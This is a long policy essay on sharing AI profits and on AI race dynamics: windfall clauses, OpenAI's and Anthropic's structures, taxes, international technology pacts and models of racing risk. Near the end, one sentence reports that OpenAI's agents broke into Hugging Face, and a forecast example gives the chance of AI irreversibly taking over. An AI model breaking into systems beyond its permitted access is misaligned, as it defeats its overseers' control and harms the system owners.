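### How the promise could fail

A company could try to earn its windfall where the clause doesn't apply. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would bind the parent company and count the profits of all its subsidiaries, wherever they earn them. Selling the AI to a company that hasn't signed wouldn't help either, because the sale price also counts as profit. If the AI is worth $3 trillion and the clause takes half of the profits, it would also take half of the sale price, so shareholders would lose by accepting less than $3 trillion.

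It is harder to stop a company from spending its profits before they count. Anthropic was making an operating loss while investors were preparing to value it at about $1.5 trillion. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) report in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* that Anthropic has committed $417 billion to future leases of computing power and infrastructure. Its owners can become extremely rich as the share price rises, without the company reporting a windfall. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues think a clause based on a company's market value is especially promising, though a company might then have to pay in a year when it made no profit.

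A company that owed hundreds of billions of dollars might refuse to pay. It would be among the most powerful organisations in the world, with the best lawyers and perhaps the best AI, and it could bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues propose choosing courts with a wide reach, making the company pay the distributor's legal fees, and giving the distributor an ownership stake and access to any AI that might help the company in court. These measures would help against a company that still obeys judges, but O'Keefe and colleagues concede that no contract can guarantee the rule of law.

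Governments could also tax or seize the profits before they are shared, since a private contract can't prevent either. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a well-designed global tax replace the clause, with an independent body deciding whether a tax qualifies. They also think that signing could make seizure less likely, because a government that seized the company would anger every country expecting a share. Fear of criticism and nationalisation has already led one company to offer to share its profits. Union Minière, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made huge profits during the development of the atomic bomb. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare, but the governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits.

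The objection most relevant to a race is that investors will prefer companies that haven't signed, leaving the more public-spirited developers short of money. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a company could pay the distributor in ordinary non-voting shares instead of cash. It could then sell new investors preferred shares, which have first claim on profits, so those investors would lose nothing to the clause. Existing owners would still bear the cost. They write that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably distorted investment.

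### OpenAI's cap and what replaced it

OpenAI tried something similar and gave it up. It began as a non-profit and in March 2019 set up a company to raise money. The company limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in, with everything above that going to the non-profit (OpenAI, 2019). Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. Fortune (2019) reported that later investors would have different limits. By 2021 new investors could apparently expect only a single-digit multiple of their investment, according to a remark by Altman quoted in the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*.

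The cap was part of investors' contracts, but OpenAI had said from the start that it might "update our implementation as the world changes." In May 2025 it announced that it would replace the cap with ordinary shares. Altman wrote in a letter (OpenAI, 2025) that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate, but not in a world of "many great AGI companies." He also wrote that the company needed hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually need trillions.

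In Bova and colleagues' model, sharing becomes more valuable as the number of competitors grows. Altman drew the opposite conclusion. This makes sense for a company that has to raise money, because investors who dislike a cap can go elsewhere when there are many AGI companies. His letter is some evidence for the objection about investors. The cap was also easy to remove because the excess belonged to OpenAI's own non-profit, which could agree to a different arrangement. An independent distributor would have had more reason to refuse.

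The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received its 26 per cent stake in place of the profits above the caps. The two arrangements divide the gains very differently. Suppose, for example, that the caps had let investors and staff take a total of $2 trillion (the real figure isn't public).

| Total gains to divide | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with a 26% stake |
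|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $3 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.78 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $18 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

Compared with the profit cap, shares leave the Foundation better off if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off if it earns the kind of windfall the cap was meant for. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation will also receive "significant additional equity" if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would make up some of the shortfall. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites Mowshowitz's argument that a fair exchange would have left the non-profit with more than half of the company.

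Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation's new tax filing. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to another $26.8 billion, which made it the largest American charity by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.02 per cent of those assets. That comparison is a little unfair, because the Foundation received the shares only in October and started the year with about $14 million.

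Its spending has grown since then. The Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). This is less than 1 per cent of its assets. American law requires private foundations to spend about 5 per cent a year, but the OpenAI Foundation isn't in that category. It has also promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against the risks of AI, though *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), which announced the commitment, set no deadline. Its first large round of grants went to 208 community organisations, all in the United States, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. Research on diseases may eventually help people everywhere, but nothing obliges the Foundation to spend a particular share abroad.

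The Foundation's ownership is the most binding part of this arrangement. The Foundation is a charity, so it must use its shares for its stated purpose, and state attorneys general can sue it if it doesn't. Its board largely decides how fast it spends and on whom. The Foundation can also appoint and replace every director of the company. But when the new structure began, all but one of the Foundation's own directors also sat on the company's board, so they would have to judge the company's conduct while helping to run it.

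### Anthropic's trust, fund and founders

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of the company's directors but has no windfall to distribute. Anthropic (2026) describes the trust as an independent body that helps the company achieve its public mission. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. This gives them more freedom to be generous than ordinary directors have, but it doesn't require any particular gift. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the company left itself "wiggle room" on this promise in the documents for its share sale.

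Part of the money comes from a Public Benefit Fund, a plan Rao (2026) reported in October in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show*, Anthropic put in 846.8 million shares, about 5 per cent of the company, which were worth roughly $74 billion a few days after trading began. The fund is more secure than a pledge because the company has already handed over the shares. It also avoids a weakness of the windfall clause, because it gains when the share price rises, even if Anthropic never makes a profit.

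The seven founders have promised even more, but their promises are far less binding. Each has about 240 million shares, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of them. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, valued the pledge at the last private share price. At the $83 that investors paid in November, it was worth $112 billion. Anthropic told investors in its filing that the pledges were "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. A founder could withdraw without breaking the law. Non-profits are nevertheless preparing to expand, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Staff have a further incentive to give, because the company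 will add up to three times what they donate, according to Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*.

These promises don't seem to have deterred investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some investors might pay less for Anthropic's shares because of the company's public duties. Anthropic then raised a record $81.3 billion. It might have raised more without the promises, but a developer can evidently give away a twentieth of itself and still raise a lot of money.

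If the founders keep their word, their gifts and the fund together will amount to about 13 per cent of the company. In the model of Bova and colleagues, a pledge of that size would reduce enmity only slightly, even if every rival matched it. The model also assumes that all the competitors support the same causes, which gives each a stake in the others' success. That shared stake matters more to the race, and both companies' promises lack it. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth depends on OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders will choose their own causes and fund them with Anthropic shares. Someone who wants to use that money to cure a disease therefore has another reason to want their own company to win.

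## Public and international ways to share the gains

Governments can tax AI developers whether or not they have pledged to share their gains, and a developer can't withdraw from a tax as a founder can from a pledge. Government options differ in who pays, who receives the money, and how easily companies can avoid them or politicians can undo them.

### Taxing profits, sales or computing power

Most countries already tax company profits, and the American federal rate is 21 per cent. A profit tax raises little from a developer that spends all its income on chips.

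In May 2025 Amodei suggested to Axios that the government could take perhaps 3 per cent of what customers pay each time they use a model. At Anthropic's present revenue, the tax would raise about $2.4 billion a year, or $7 for each American. A developer can't avoid this tax by spending its profits, but its customers would probably pay part of it through higher prices. In October 2025 Anthropic included taxes of this kind in a list of policies worth exploring, without endorsing them.

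A developer would owe a tax on computing power before it had sold anything. The tax would apply equally to a model that designs medicines and one that writes advertisements, and a developer could avoid it by training its models in another country. It would also make computing more expensive, which in Jensen and colleagues' model makes a race safer only if safety becomes much harder to achieve as systems become more capable. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood favour relying more on consumption taxes as wages shrink. They would tax AI systems later, if those systems come to use up much of the economy's output.

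Whether a tax slows the race depends on which profits it takes. In Gan's baseline, the winner's prize is three times what each developer keeps whether or not it wins. A 50 per cent tax on everything halves both amounts, so the prize is still three times as large and developers race just as hard. A two-thirds tax on the prize alone would make the two amounts equal, which greatly reduces the risk in Gan's model. To slow the race, a government would therefore have to tax very large profits at a higher rate than ordinary ones.

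### Public shares, dividends and free access

Governments can also own part of the companies. In March 2025, three months before he became South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung suggested that if the country produced a company like Nvidia, the public might own 30 per cent of it. That August the Trump administration took about 10 per cent of the chip maker Intel in return for grants the company was due to receive. In 2021 Altman had proposed a broader scheme in which large American companies would give 2.5 per cent of their market value each year, in shares, to a fund for all adults.

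Like Anthropic's fund, a government with shares in a developer can gain even if the developer reports no profit, but it loses money if it makes that developer slow down. *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) points out that governments already have reason to protect their own technology giants, because the whole country shares in what these companies earn abroad. When the European Union investigated Google, for example, the United States accused Europe of being anti-American. Owning shares in a developer would give a government one more reason to protect it.

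Since 1976, Alaska's constitution has required the state to put at least a quarter of its royalties from oil and other minerals into a public fund. The fund was worth more than $80 billion in 2025, and nearly every resident, including children, gets the same yearly payment from it. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments hadn't reduced the share of Alaskans with jobs, although more people worked part-time.

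Alaska's constitution protects the state's savings but not its dividend. Politicians set the payment each year, and it comes out of the same money as schools and other services. After oil prices collapsed, the governor cut the 2016 payment by half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

To pay as much as Alaska's fund, an American AI fund that paid out 5 per cent of its value each year would need $6.8 trillion, enough to give 340 million Americans $1,000 each. At the same payout rate, a 10 per cent stake in a developer worth $1.5 trillion would give each of them about $22 a year.

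Free access to AI is much cheaper, since serving one more user costs little. In November 2025 OpenAI began offering Indians a free year of its low-priced ChatGPT plan, which also won it customers in a huge market. Because a company can end such an offer at any time, a government may choose to pay for access instead, or use AI to improve public services. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Lee proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society" in September, in which AI-based healthcare, housing and social security would benefit people everywhere.

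| | Who pays | Who receives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on profits | Owners of profitable developers | The country where a company books its profits | The company spends its profits or books them elsewhere |
| Tax on AI sales | Developers and their customers | The country where the customers live | Higher prices discourage useful work |
| Tax on computing power | Owners and users of data centres | The country where the data centres stand | Developers build elsewhere |
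| Public shares | Taxpayers, or existing shareholders | The government or its fund | The government protects its own investment |
| Cash dividend | Whoever fills the fund | Every resident | Politicians cut it |
| Free access | Developers or taxpayers | People with a device and internet access | The offer ends, or people can't get online |

A country with no developers and few data centres could gain from taxing AI sales or from free access to AI, but the other taxes would bring it almost nothing.

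### How a whole country can lose

Suppose a bank in a poor country employs 1,000 clerks at $5,000 a year each, and the government takes a fifth of their pay in tax. The bank then replaces them with an AI service from a foreign developer, which costs $3 million a year. Its profits rise by $2 million, of which the government takes 30 per cent. The government gains $600,000 from the bank but loses $1 million from the clerks. Unless the clerks find other work, the country as a whole is $3 million poorer each year, because the bank's payments to the developer go abroad.

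Korinek and Stiglitz show that something similar can happen through world prices, even to a country that doesn't use AI. In their simplest model, the world produces output *Y* from capital *K* and labour *L*:

*Y* = *K*ᵅ*L*¹⁻ᵅ.

Workers receive a share 1 − α of output. Automation makes production rely more on capital, which raises α. Suppose there are three units of capital for each worker and α rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Output per worker rises by 12 per cent, from 1.55 to 1.73. But the workers' share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, so the wage falls by 7 per cent, from 0.93 to 0.87. A country that owns no capital and earns its income by exporting simple manufactured goods would lose 7 per cent of that income while the world as a whole got richer. AI that reduces the need for oil or metals could also lower the income of a country that exports them.

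The same change would raise wages if there were more than about 6.2 units of capital per worker. Higher returns also encourage people to save and invest, and in the simplest version of the model, workers end up better off in the long run. But unskilled workers can lose permanently if skilled workers capture the gains, or if land and natural resources are scarce. Korinek and Stiglitz think that China may be among the winners, and that countries with ageing populations will adjust more easily because many displaced workers can retire.

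They wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and stressed how little anyone knew. The studies they cite put the share of jobs at risk at between 9 per cent and almost half. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of a large loss of work would justify preparing for it.

When winners and losers live in the same country, its government can tax the winners to help the losers, but no institution can do that across borders. Poor countries also struggle to tax foreign companies, because a multinational can set the prices its subsidiaries charge each other so that its profits appear where taxes are low. Meanwhile, its services take business from local firms that used to pay tax.

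Korinek and Stiglitz suggest dividing a company's worldwide profits between countries by a formula. The choice of formula can greatly change how much each country can tax. Suppose a developer makes $100 billion in profit and a group of poor countries has 20 per cent of its users but only 4 per cent of its sales. These countries could tax $4 billion of the profit if the formula counted only sales, but $12 billion if it gave equal weight to sales and users.

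Korinek and Stiglitz also discuss a global minimum tax, to stop countries from competing to offer the lowest rate. More than 130 countries agreed on a 15 per cent minimum in October 2021, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main rules. The plan to tax more of the largest companies' profits where their customers live has never taken effect.

A country can also get a share of AI profits by buying stock in AI companies. Norway has no leading developer, but its oil fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares, including shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. The countries with the most to lose from automation don't have the savings to do this.

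### What rich countries could share, and why

Markets will spread some of the gains without help. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a GovAI report, notes that people in most countries could already use ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude by January 2025, so deliberate sharing may sometimes be unnecessary. But about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, which they would need to use even a free chatbot. The report cites a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47 per cent of city dwellers were online, but only 12 per cent of people in rural areas.

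Dennis and colleagues find three motives for sharing AI's benefits across borders. The first is to reduce poverty and help poor countries grow. The second is self-determination, which means letting countries build and regulate AI to suit themselves instead of depending on foreign systems. The third is the giver's own interest, since sharing can win allies and customers, persuade countries to adopt safety rules, and make losing a race less frightening. The table compares the main options by these motives.

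| What a country shares | Motive it suits best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Reducing poverty | Recipients still depend on foreign AI |
| Access to models | Better services, and new customers for the giver | The giver can cut it off |
| Computing power | Self-determination | Recipients could train dangerous models |
| Know-how and data | Self-determination | Trained people often emigrate |

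A government that lends computing power over the internet can adjust or withdraw it at any time, which makes lending safer for the giver and riskier for recipients who come to rely on it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use this dependence to extract political concessions. Know-how is harder to take back, but a country can lose it when trained people leave. Only about a fifth of the AI researchers who had trained in India were still there in 2022.

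The United Nations has concentrated on computing power, data and skills. In February 2026 its secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a fund to help developing countries, with a target of $3 billion (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). Spread over the roughly 6.5 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, that would be 46 cents each. In July, delegations from 163 countries met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked the delegations there to set up the fund. In September the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo backed the fund, which was still a proposal.

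By then AI had become a main subject at the UN. Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of the 194 speeches at that month's General Assembly mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that international discussion of AI must not "drift toward global governance." A large fund is unlikely without American support, because so much of the money and computing power is in the United States.

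Countries without leading developers have something to bargain with. Jahangir and Hendrix report that Congo and South Africa both linked AI to the critical minerals they produce, such as cobalt. Countries without leading developers could also refuse to cooperate with a slowdown. Pakistan's foreign minister took calls for a slowdown seriously but said that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", and Nigeria's vice president said his country refused to surrender its technological future to "paranoia". If a safety agreement keeps the best AI in a few countries, the others will see it as a way to protect a monopoly unless they get something in return.

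### Trading technology for restraint

*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States could use money or monitored access to its best models to win international agreements. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) asks when such a trade would last. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they aren't building bombs.

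In their model, a leading state and a lagging state can each pay for research. Research sometimes leads to a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. One discovery will eventually be a breakthrough that benefits the state that makes it and harms the other, but nobody knows in advance which discovery it will be.

Under the pact, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either breaks the pact, both race from then on. The laggard gets tested technology without paying for research, and the leader is certain to reach the breakthrough first. Accidents are half as common because only one state is doing research. Stafford and Trager suggest that in practice the laggard might give up only the most dangerous line of work.

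The next table applies the model to one of the paper's examples, in which the harm to a state from losing is four times the benefit from winning. The gap is the number of discoveries the trailing state is behind. The middle columns show how much each state gains by keeping the pact instead of breaking it, in units of the cost of one period of research.

| Gap | Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from the pact | Leader's gain from the pact | Result |
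|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | The laggard races |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | The pact holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

Both the leader and the laggard prefer the pact only when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it has too good a chance of winning to give up. If it is three behind, it would accept the pact, but its chance of winning is so small that the leader would rather keep its own discoveries and take that risk.

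Lower stakes don't lead to sharing. If losing were only a quarter as bad, the laggard would accept the pact at any gap, but the leader would have too little to fear from a race to ever share. If everyday AI discoveries are worth little, a distant laggard gives up without being offered anything, but if they are worth enough, both states race at every gap. If accidents would be very harmful, a leader may share even with a distant laggard to stop it from causing them.

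Paying a laggard not to race can work less well than sharing technology with it. While the leader pays the laggard not to do research, the gap between them keeps growing. Eventually the laggard can no longer threaten to race, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and starts racing before it happens. The leader foresees that too, so the deal can fail before it begins. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard's threat remains real. Still, in some of the cases that Stafford and Trager examined, payments would work where sharing technology would not.

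Stafford and Trager found that the pact can survive some secrecy. In some cases it lasts even though the leader can't see whether the laggard is doing research, because secret research costs money and an accident would expose it. In another version, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands over one at fixed intervals. That pact can collapse through bad luck, because the laggard can't tell a leader that has discovered nothing for a while from one that is withholding discoveries.

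China seems a poor candidate for such a pact because it is so close behind the United States that its government may think it has too good a chance of catching up to stop. Dennis and colleagues mention France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies might one day reach the frontier. These countries might accept a pact more readily, but the United States may not see them as enough of a threat to be worth paying.

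### What the nuclear bargain shows

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that many more countries might soon have nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could probably build them, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and gained help with nuclear power.

The negotiations fit the model fairly well. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should stop nuclear weapons technology from spreading. Many other countries objected that this gave them nothing. Some of them were close to being able to build a bomb, so the superpowers took the objection seriously. These countries were still far enough behind to accept a deal, and the final text guaranteed access to peaceful nuclear technology.

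Historians disagree about how much the offer of technology mattered. Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, argues that the United States wasn't committed to helping members when it backed the treaty, and it also shared nuclear technology with some countries that stayed outside. A nuclear-armed ally's promise to defend them gave many countries another reason to do without a bomb.

Nuclear assistance can also spread the weapons it is meant to prevent. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Several studies find that countries receiving nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue weapons, although one also finds that joining the treaty makes a country less likely to start a weapons programme. After India's test, most suppliers helped only countries that had accepted non-proliferation agreements, and Rebecca Gibbons found that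 this persuaded some countries to join.

The treaty restrained the leaders much less. The United States and the Soviet Union kept adding warheads to their long-range missiles until the late 1980s. A similar AI treaty might keep other countries out of the race without slowing the United States or China.

Inspectors can also check whether a country is enriching uranium far beyond what a power station needs. AI has no equally clear dividing line, because the same general model may help a chemist find a medicine or a poison.

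### Objections to sharing, and some answers

The most serious danger is that shared AI helps someone build a weapon or attack computer networks. A government that hands over a model can't take it back. The government could instead offer supervised access, or share tools that mainly protect people. Dennis and colleagues mention systems that defend against cyberattacks or detect new epidemics. They also note that the United States already gives China data that helps prevent satellite collisions, because a collision would threaten both countries' satellites.

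Sharing could also create new competitors, and a weak laggard may become dangerous as it catches up, as in the earlier model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. The pact avoids this by keeping the gap constant, but real governments would struggle to agree on what counts as one discovery. They could instead set a delay, such as two years, and have the leader hand over everything it knew that long ago. But a two-year-old model may still be dangerous, and the leader would have to be sure the laggard wasn't secretly improving it.

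The hardest objection is that a leader may break its promise to share the gains once it has won. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader never shares the final breakthrough, and afterwards the laggard has nothing left to threaten it with. Countries that doubt they will get their share later can ask for something now, such as equity in the leading developers or data centres on their own territory. This would make the offer more believable, but it would cost the leader more and give it less control. Recipients who owned the chips in those data centres outright would no longer depend on the leader's promise, but they could use the chips to start racing.

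## Why reliable answers are hard to obtain

A government might want to know whether a race would become safer if developers published their progress, if there were fewer developers, if one held back or if they shared the prize. The models' results conflict. In the table, a dash means that a model has no result on the question.

| | Openness about progress | More developers | One developer's restraint | Sharing the prize |
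|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more dangerous | Usually more dangerous | – | Safer |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Usually safer | – | – | Safer if rivals are level |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | – | More dangerous | Safer, because rivals slow too | – |
| Gan | Much safer if everyone publishes everything at once | More dangerous | Somewhat safer | Much safer |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Safer, unless the hazard is very low | – | Briefly safer, or lastingly if the rival slows too | Safer only if the hazard is high enough |
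| Bova and colleagues | – | – | – | Safer if the pledge is large |

The disagreement about openness comes mainly from what rivals can do with the information. A team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues chooses its precautions once, so it can respond to news of a close rival only by taking fewer precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which makes a small lead matter less and weakens that response. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching each other, so they can also use the news to catch a rival that breaks a promise. In Gan's model, "openness" means that developers receive each other's research findings, so nobody can stay ahead. A law that only made developers publish test scores would show who was leading without helping the others catch up, so Gan's result doesn't support it.

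The models mostly predict that more developers mean more risk. But they all share the assumptions that the fastest developer wins and that safety work slows development, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

The models differ less than they seem to on how much one developer's restraint reduces the risk. When one of the three developers in Gan's model almost stops, each of the others has nearly an even chance of the prize instead of one in three. Because its prospects are already better, another month's head start improves them by about 2.25 per cent instead of 2.5 per cent. The others therefore slow only a little, and the risk falls by 27 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would bring. The earlier example of firms dividing fixed resources gives a similar result. Suppose each of three firms spends 25 per cent of its resources on speed,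 and one halves that share. The other two then do best to cut theirs to 22.5 per cent. The risk falls from 25 to about 20 per cent, a little over a third of the reduction if all three halved their spending.

Fudenberg and Koh's formulas suggest that sharing profits discourages racing only up to a point. In the earlier example, a firm that races alone for a year raises its profits by 10 per cent and lowers its rival's by 6 per cent. If each firm gives the other a quarter of its profits, racing alone brings the racer only about 6 per cent while the two are nearly level. Racing then stops being stable at a hazard of about 3 per cent a year instead of 5. But below 2 per cent, both would still rather race than pace however they split the profits, because sharing doesn't change what they gain by growing together. Sharing helps Gan's developers much more, because they face so much danger that they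 would all prefer to go slowly.

### A risk nobody can measure

These answers depend heavily on the chance of disaster. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on LessWrong, lets readers enter their own estimate with a slider. In the opening two-developer example, a developer gains by hurrying past a careful rival only if the chance of disaster from hurrying is below 25 per cent. Above that level, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma, in which it is also stable for both developers to be careful.

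Gan's figure of 75 per cent comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in August 2026. The group wrote that it was highly uncertain and gave the number "for the sake of example". In the example, three companies go through an 18-month takeoff, and AI has a 75 per cent chance of irreversibly taking over if they develop it at full speed. The chance falls to about 40 per cent if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it.

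Gan used all four numbers. He set the productivity of safety research by assuming that a one-year pause would also reduce the risk to 40 per cent, although the group had given that figure for a different policy. He assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on research, and attributed to the contest for the prize whatever discounting and the hazard externality couldn't explain. If pride or a founder's faith in his own company also makes developers hurry, his estimate of the contest's effect includes that too.

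Gan repeated the calculation with a risk of 25 per cent. He took this figure from Samotsvety Forecasting's 2022 estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100.

| | 75% risk at full speed | 25% risk at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk under a common rule | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| What a month of delay must be worth to a racing developer | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| The same, as a multiple of what a common rule requires | 33 | 6.9 |
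| Research share if a lottery awards the prize | 0.33% | 5.2% |
| Part of the extra risk due to the contest, averaged over both orders of removal | 65% | 44% |

A common rule still removes most of the risk, but it now lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Other changes matter less. If the takeoff takes 36 months instead of 18 and the full-speed risk stays at 75 per cent, a common rule reduces the risk to about 4 per cent instead of 6.

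The model can't reproduce the assumed speed if the full-speed risk is below about 11.8 per cent. At 10 per cent, another month of delay is worth only 0.63 per cent. Developers would require 0.75 per cent even without a prize to win, so they would go faster than Gan assumed. This is a serious limitation, because Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates were 5 to 10 per cent. Those surveys didn't assume a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier than the average future. But someone who thinks even a full-speed takeoff carries only a 10 per cent risk can't use Gan's model to judge how much the prize matters.

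### Missing figures and few precedents

Better data on developers' behaviour could replace some of these assumptions. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, listed what outsiders would need to know about AI that automates AI research, including how each company divides its computing power. The institute found that the law doesn't require companies to disclose most of this information. Even the California and New York laws on safety frameworks wouldn't have required OpenAI to reveal that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

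The figures that companies publish voluntarily, such as Anthropic's estimate for one week in July, are scarce and hard to compare. AI Futures Project thinks companies are unlikely to publish them on their own because doing so doesn't help them compete. It also expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, which leaves each company a lot of freedom in what it counts as safety work.

Even an accurate percentage can mislead. If a company doubles its computing power while the share used for safety falls from 10 to 6 per cent, it does 20 per cent more safety computing than before. The company could cite the rising total while its critics cite the falling share. Neither figure would show how much safety computing the company would have done without rivals.

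Only a few past races are comparable. Governments built the atomic bomb, long-range missiles and the first satellites, and they didn't depend on customers or investors. Companies have run many races for patents, but a drug company that fails doesn't usually destroy its competitors too. With so few cases, researchers can't separate the effects of secrecy, hostility and the number of rivals, especially when nobody recorded how much safety the competitors gave up. The record also can't include a race that killed everyone, so our survival of the earlier ones is weaker reassurance than it seems.

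### Interested witnesses and forecasts that change events

The people who know most about the leading models usually work for the companies that build them, and many own shares. Investors lose money if a slowdown cuts profits. Officials who want larger budgets or tighter chip controls have a reason to describe China as close behind, and people who want less regulation can make the same claim. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argues that no single developer should decide the pace of AI. That's sensible, but OpenAI is also proposing rules for itself and its competitors.

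Independent researchers have ties and commitments too. The AI Futures Project, which supplied Gan's risk figures, argues for slower development. Gan studies the incentives of companies including Anthropic, and he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the code and edit his paper. He checked the results himself, and nothing suggests that using Claude biased them in Anthropic's favour.

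A statement deserves more weight when it hurts the person or company making it. Anthropic gained little by admitting that its tests often can't show whether a model has passed a danger threshold. A developer's call for industry-wide rules is harder to interpret, because in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, even a purely selfish developer might want them.

Forecasts can also influence the race they describe. When both racing and pacing are stable, as they can be in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a forecast that everyone believes can determine which one occurs. If the forecast is of a race, the firms will race and the forecaster will appear to have understood them, even though an equally trusted forecast of restraint could have come true instead. Conversely, if a warning of disaster persuades developers to take more care and nothing happens, people may conclude that the warning was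 wrong.

### What 272 experts thought

Researchers can at least ask many informed people and see where they agree. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. 214 people completed all three rounds.

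The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and the experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

The experts rated competition between developers or states as one of the most serious risks. They gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they put the chance that it causes a catastrophe by 2030 at 16.6 per cent if governments and companies carry on as they are, and at 7 per cent if governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. This was one of the largest drops in the survey.

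That drop might mean that the experts consider competition fairly easy to control, or it might reflect how high the risk was to begin with. Saeri and colleagues say they can't tell which. They also didn't specify what the efforts would be, so one expert may have imagined a treaty and another a few more safety tests. A government therefore can't use the 7 per cent figure to choose between policies.

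The experts also rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers of general-purpose AI and governments as the most responsible for addressing them. This fits the idea that those who choose how fast AI is developed don't bear most of the harm.

Experts disagreed more than the averages suggest. Saeri and colleagues set a strict test for consensus on vulnerability and responsibility, but applied no such test to severity. Experts disagreed most about how likely the worst outcomes were, so 16.6 per cent is an average of very different opinions. When all participants chose the three risks that worried them most, only 27 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Competition wasn't among the top five.

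The panel may also have been more worried than other experts. Some people nominated themselves, and only a fifth of the 826 people whom the researchers directly invited completed the survey. Earlier studies suggest that specialists often assign higher probabilities to extreme events than people with good forecasting records do. Many of the study's co-authors also sat on the panel, including The Anh Han, who worked on the race experiments described earlier, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has written about AI races since at least 2018. Where the survey agrees with research on races, this may be partly because some of the same people contributed to both.

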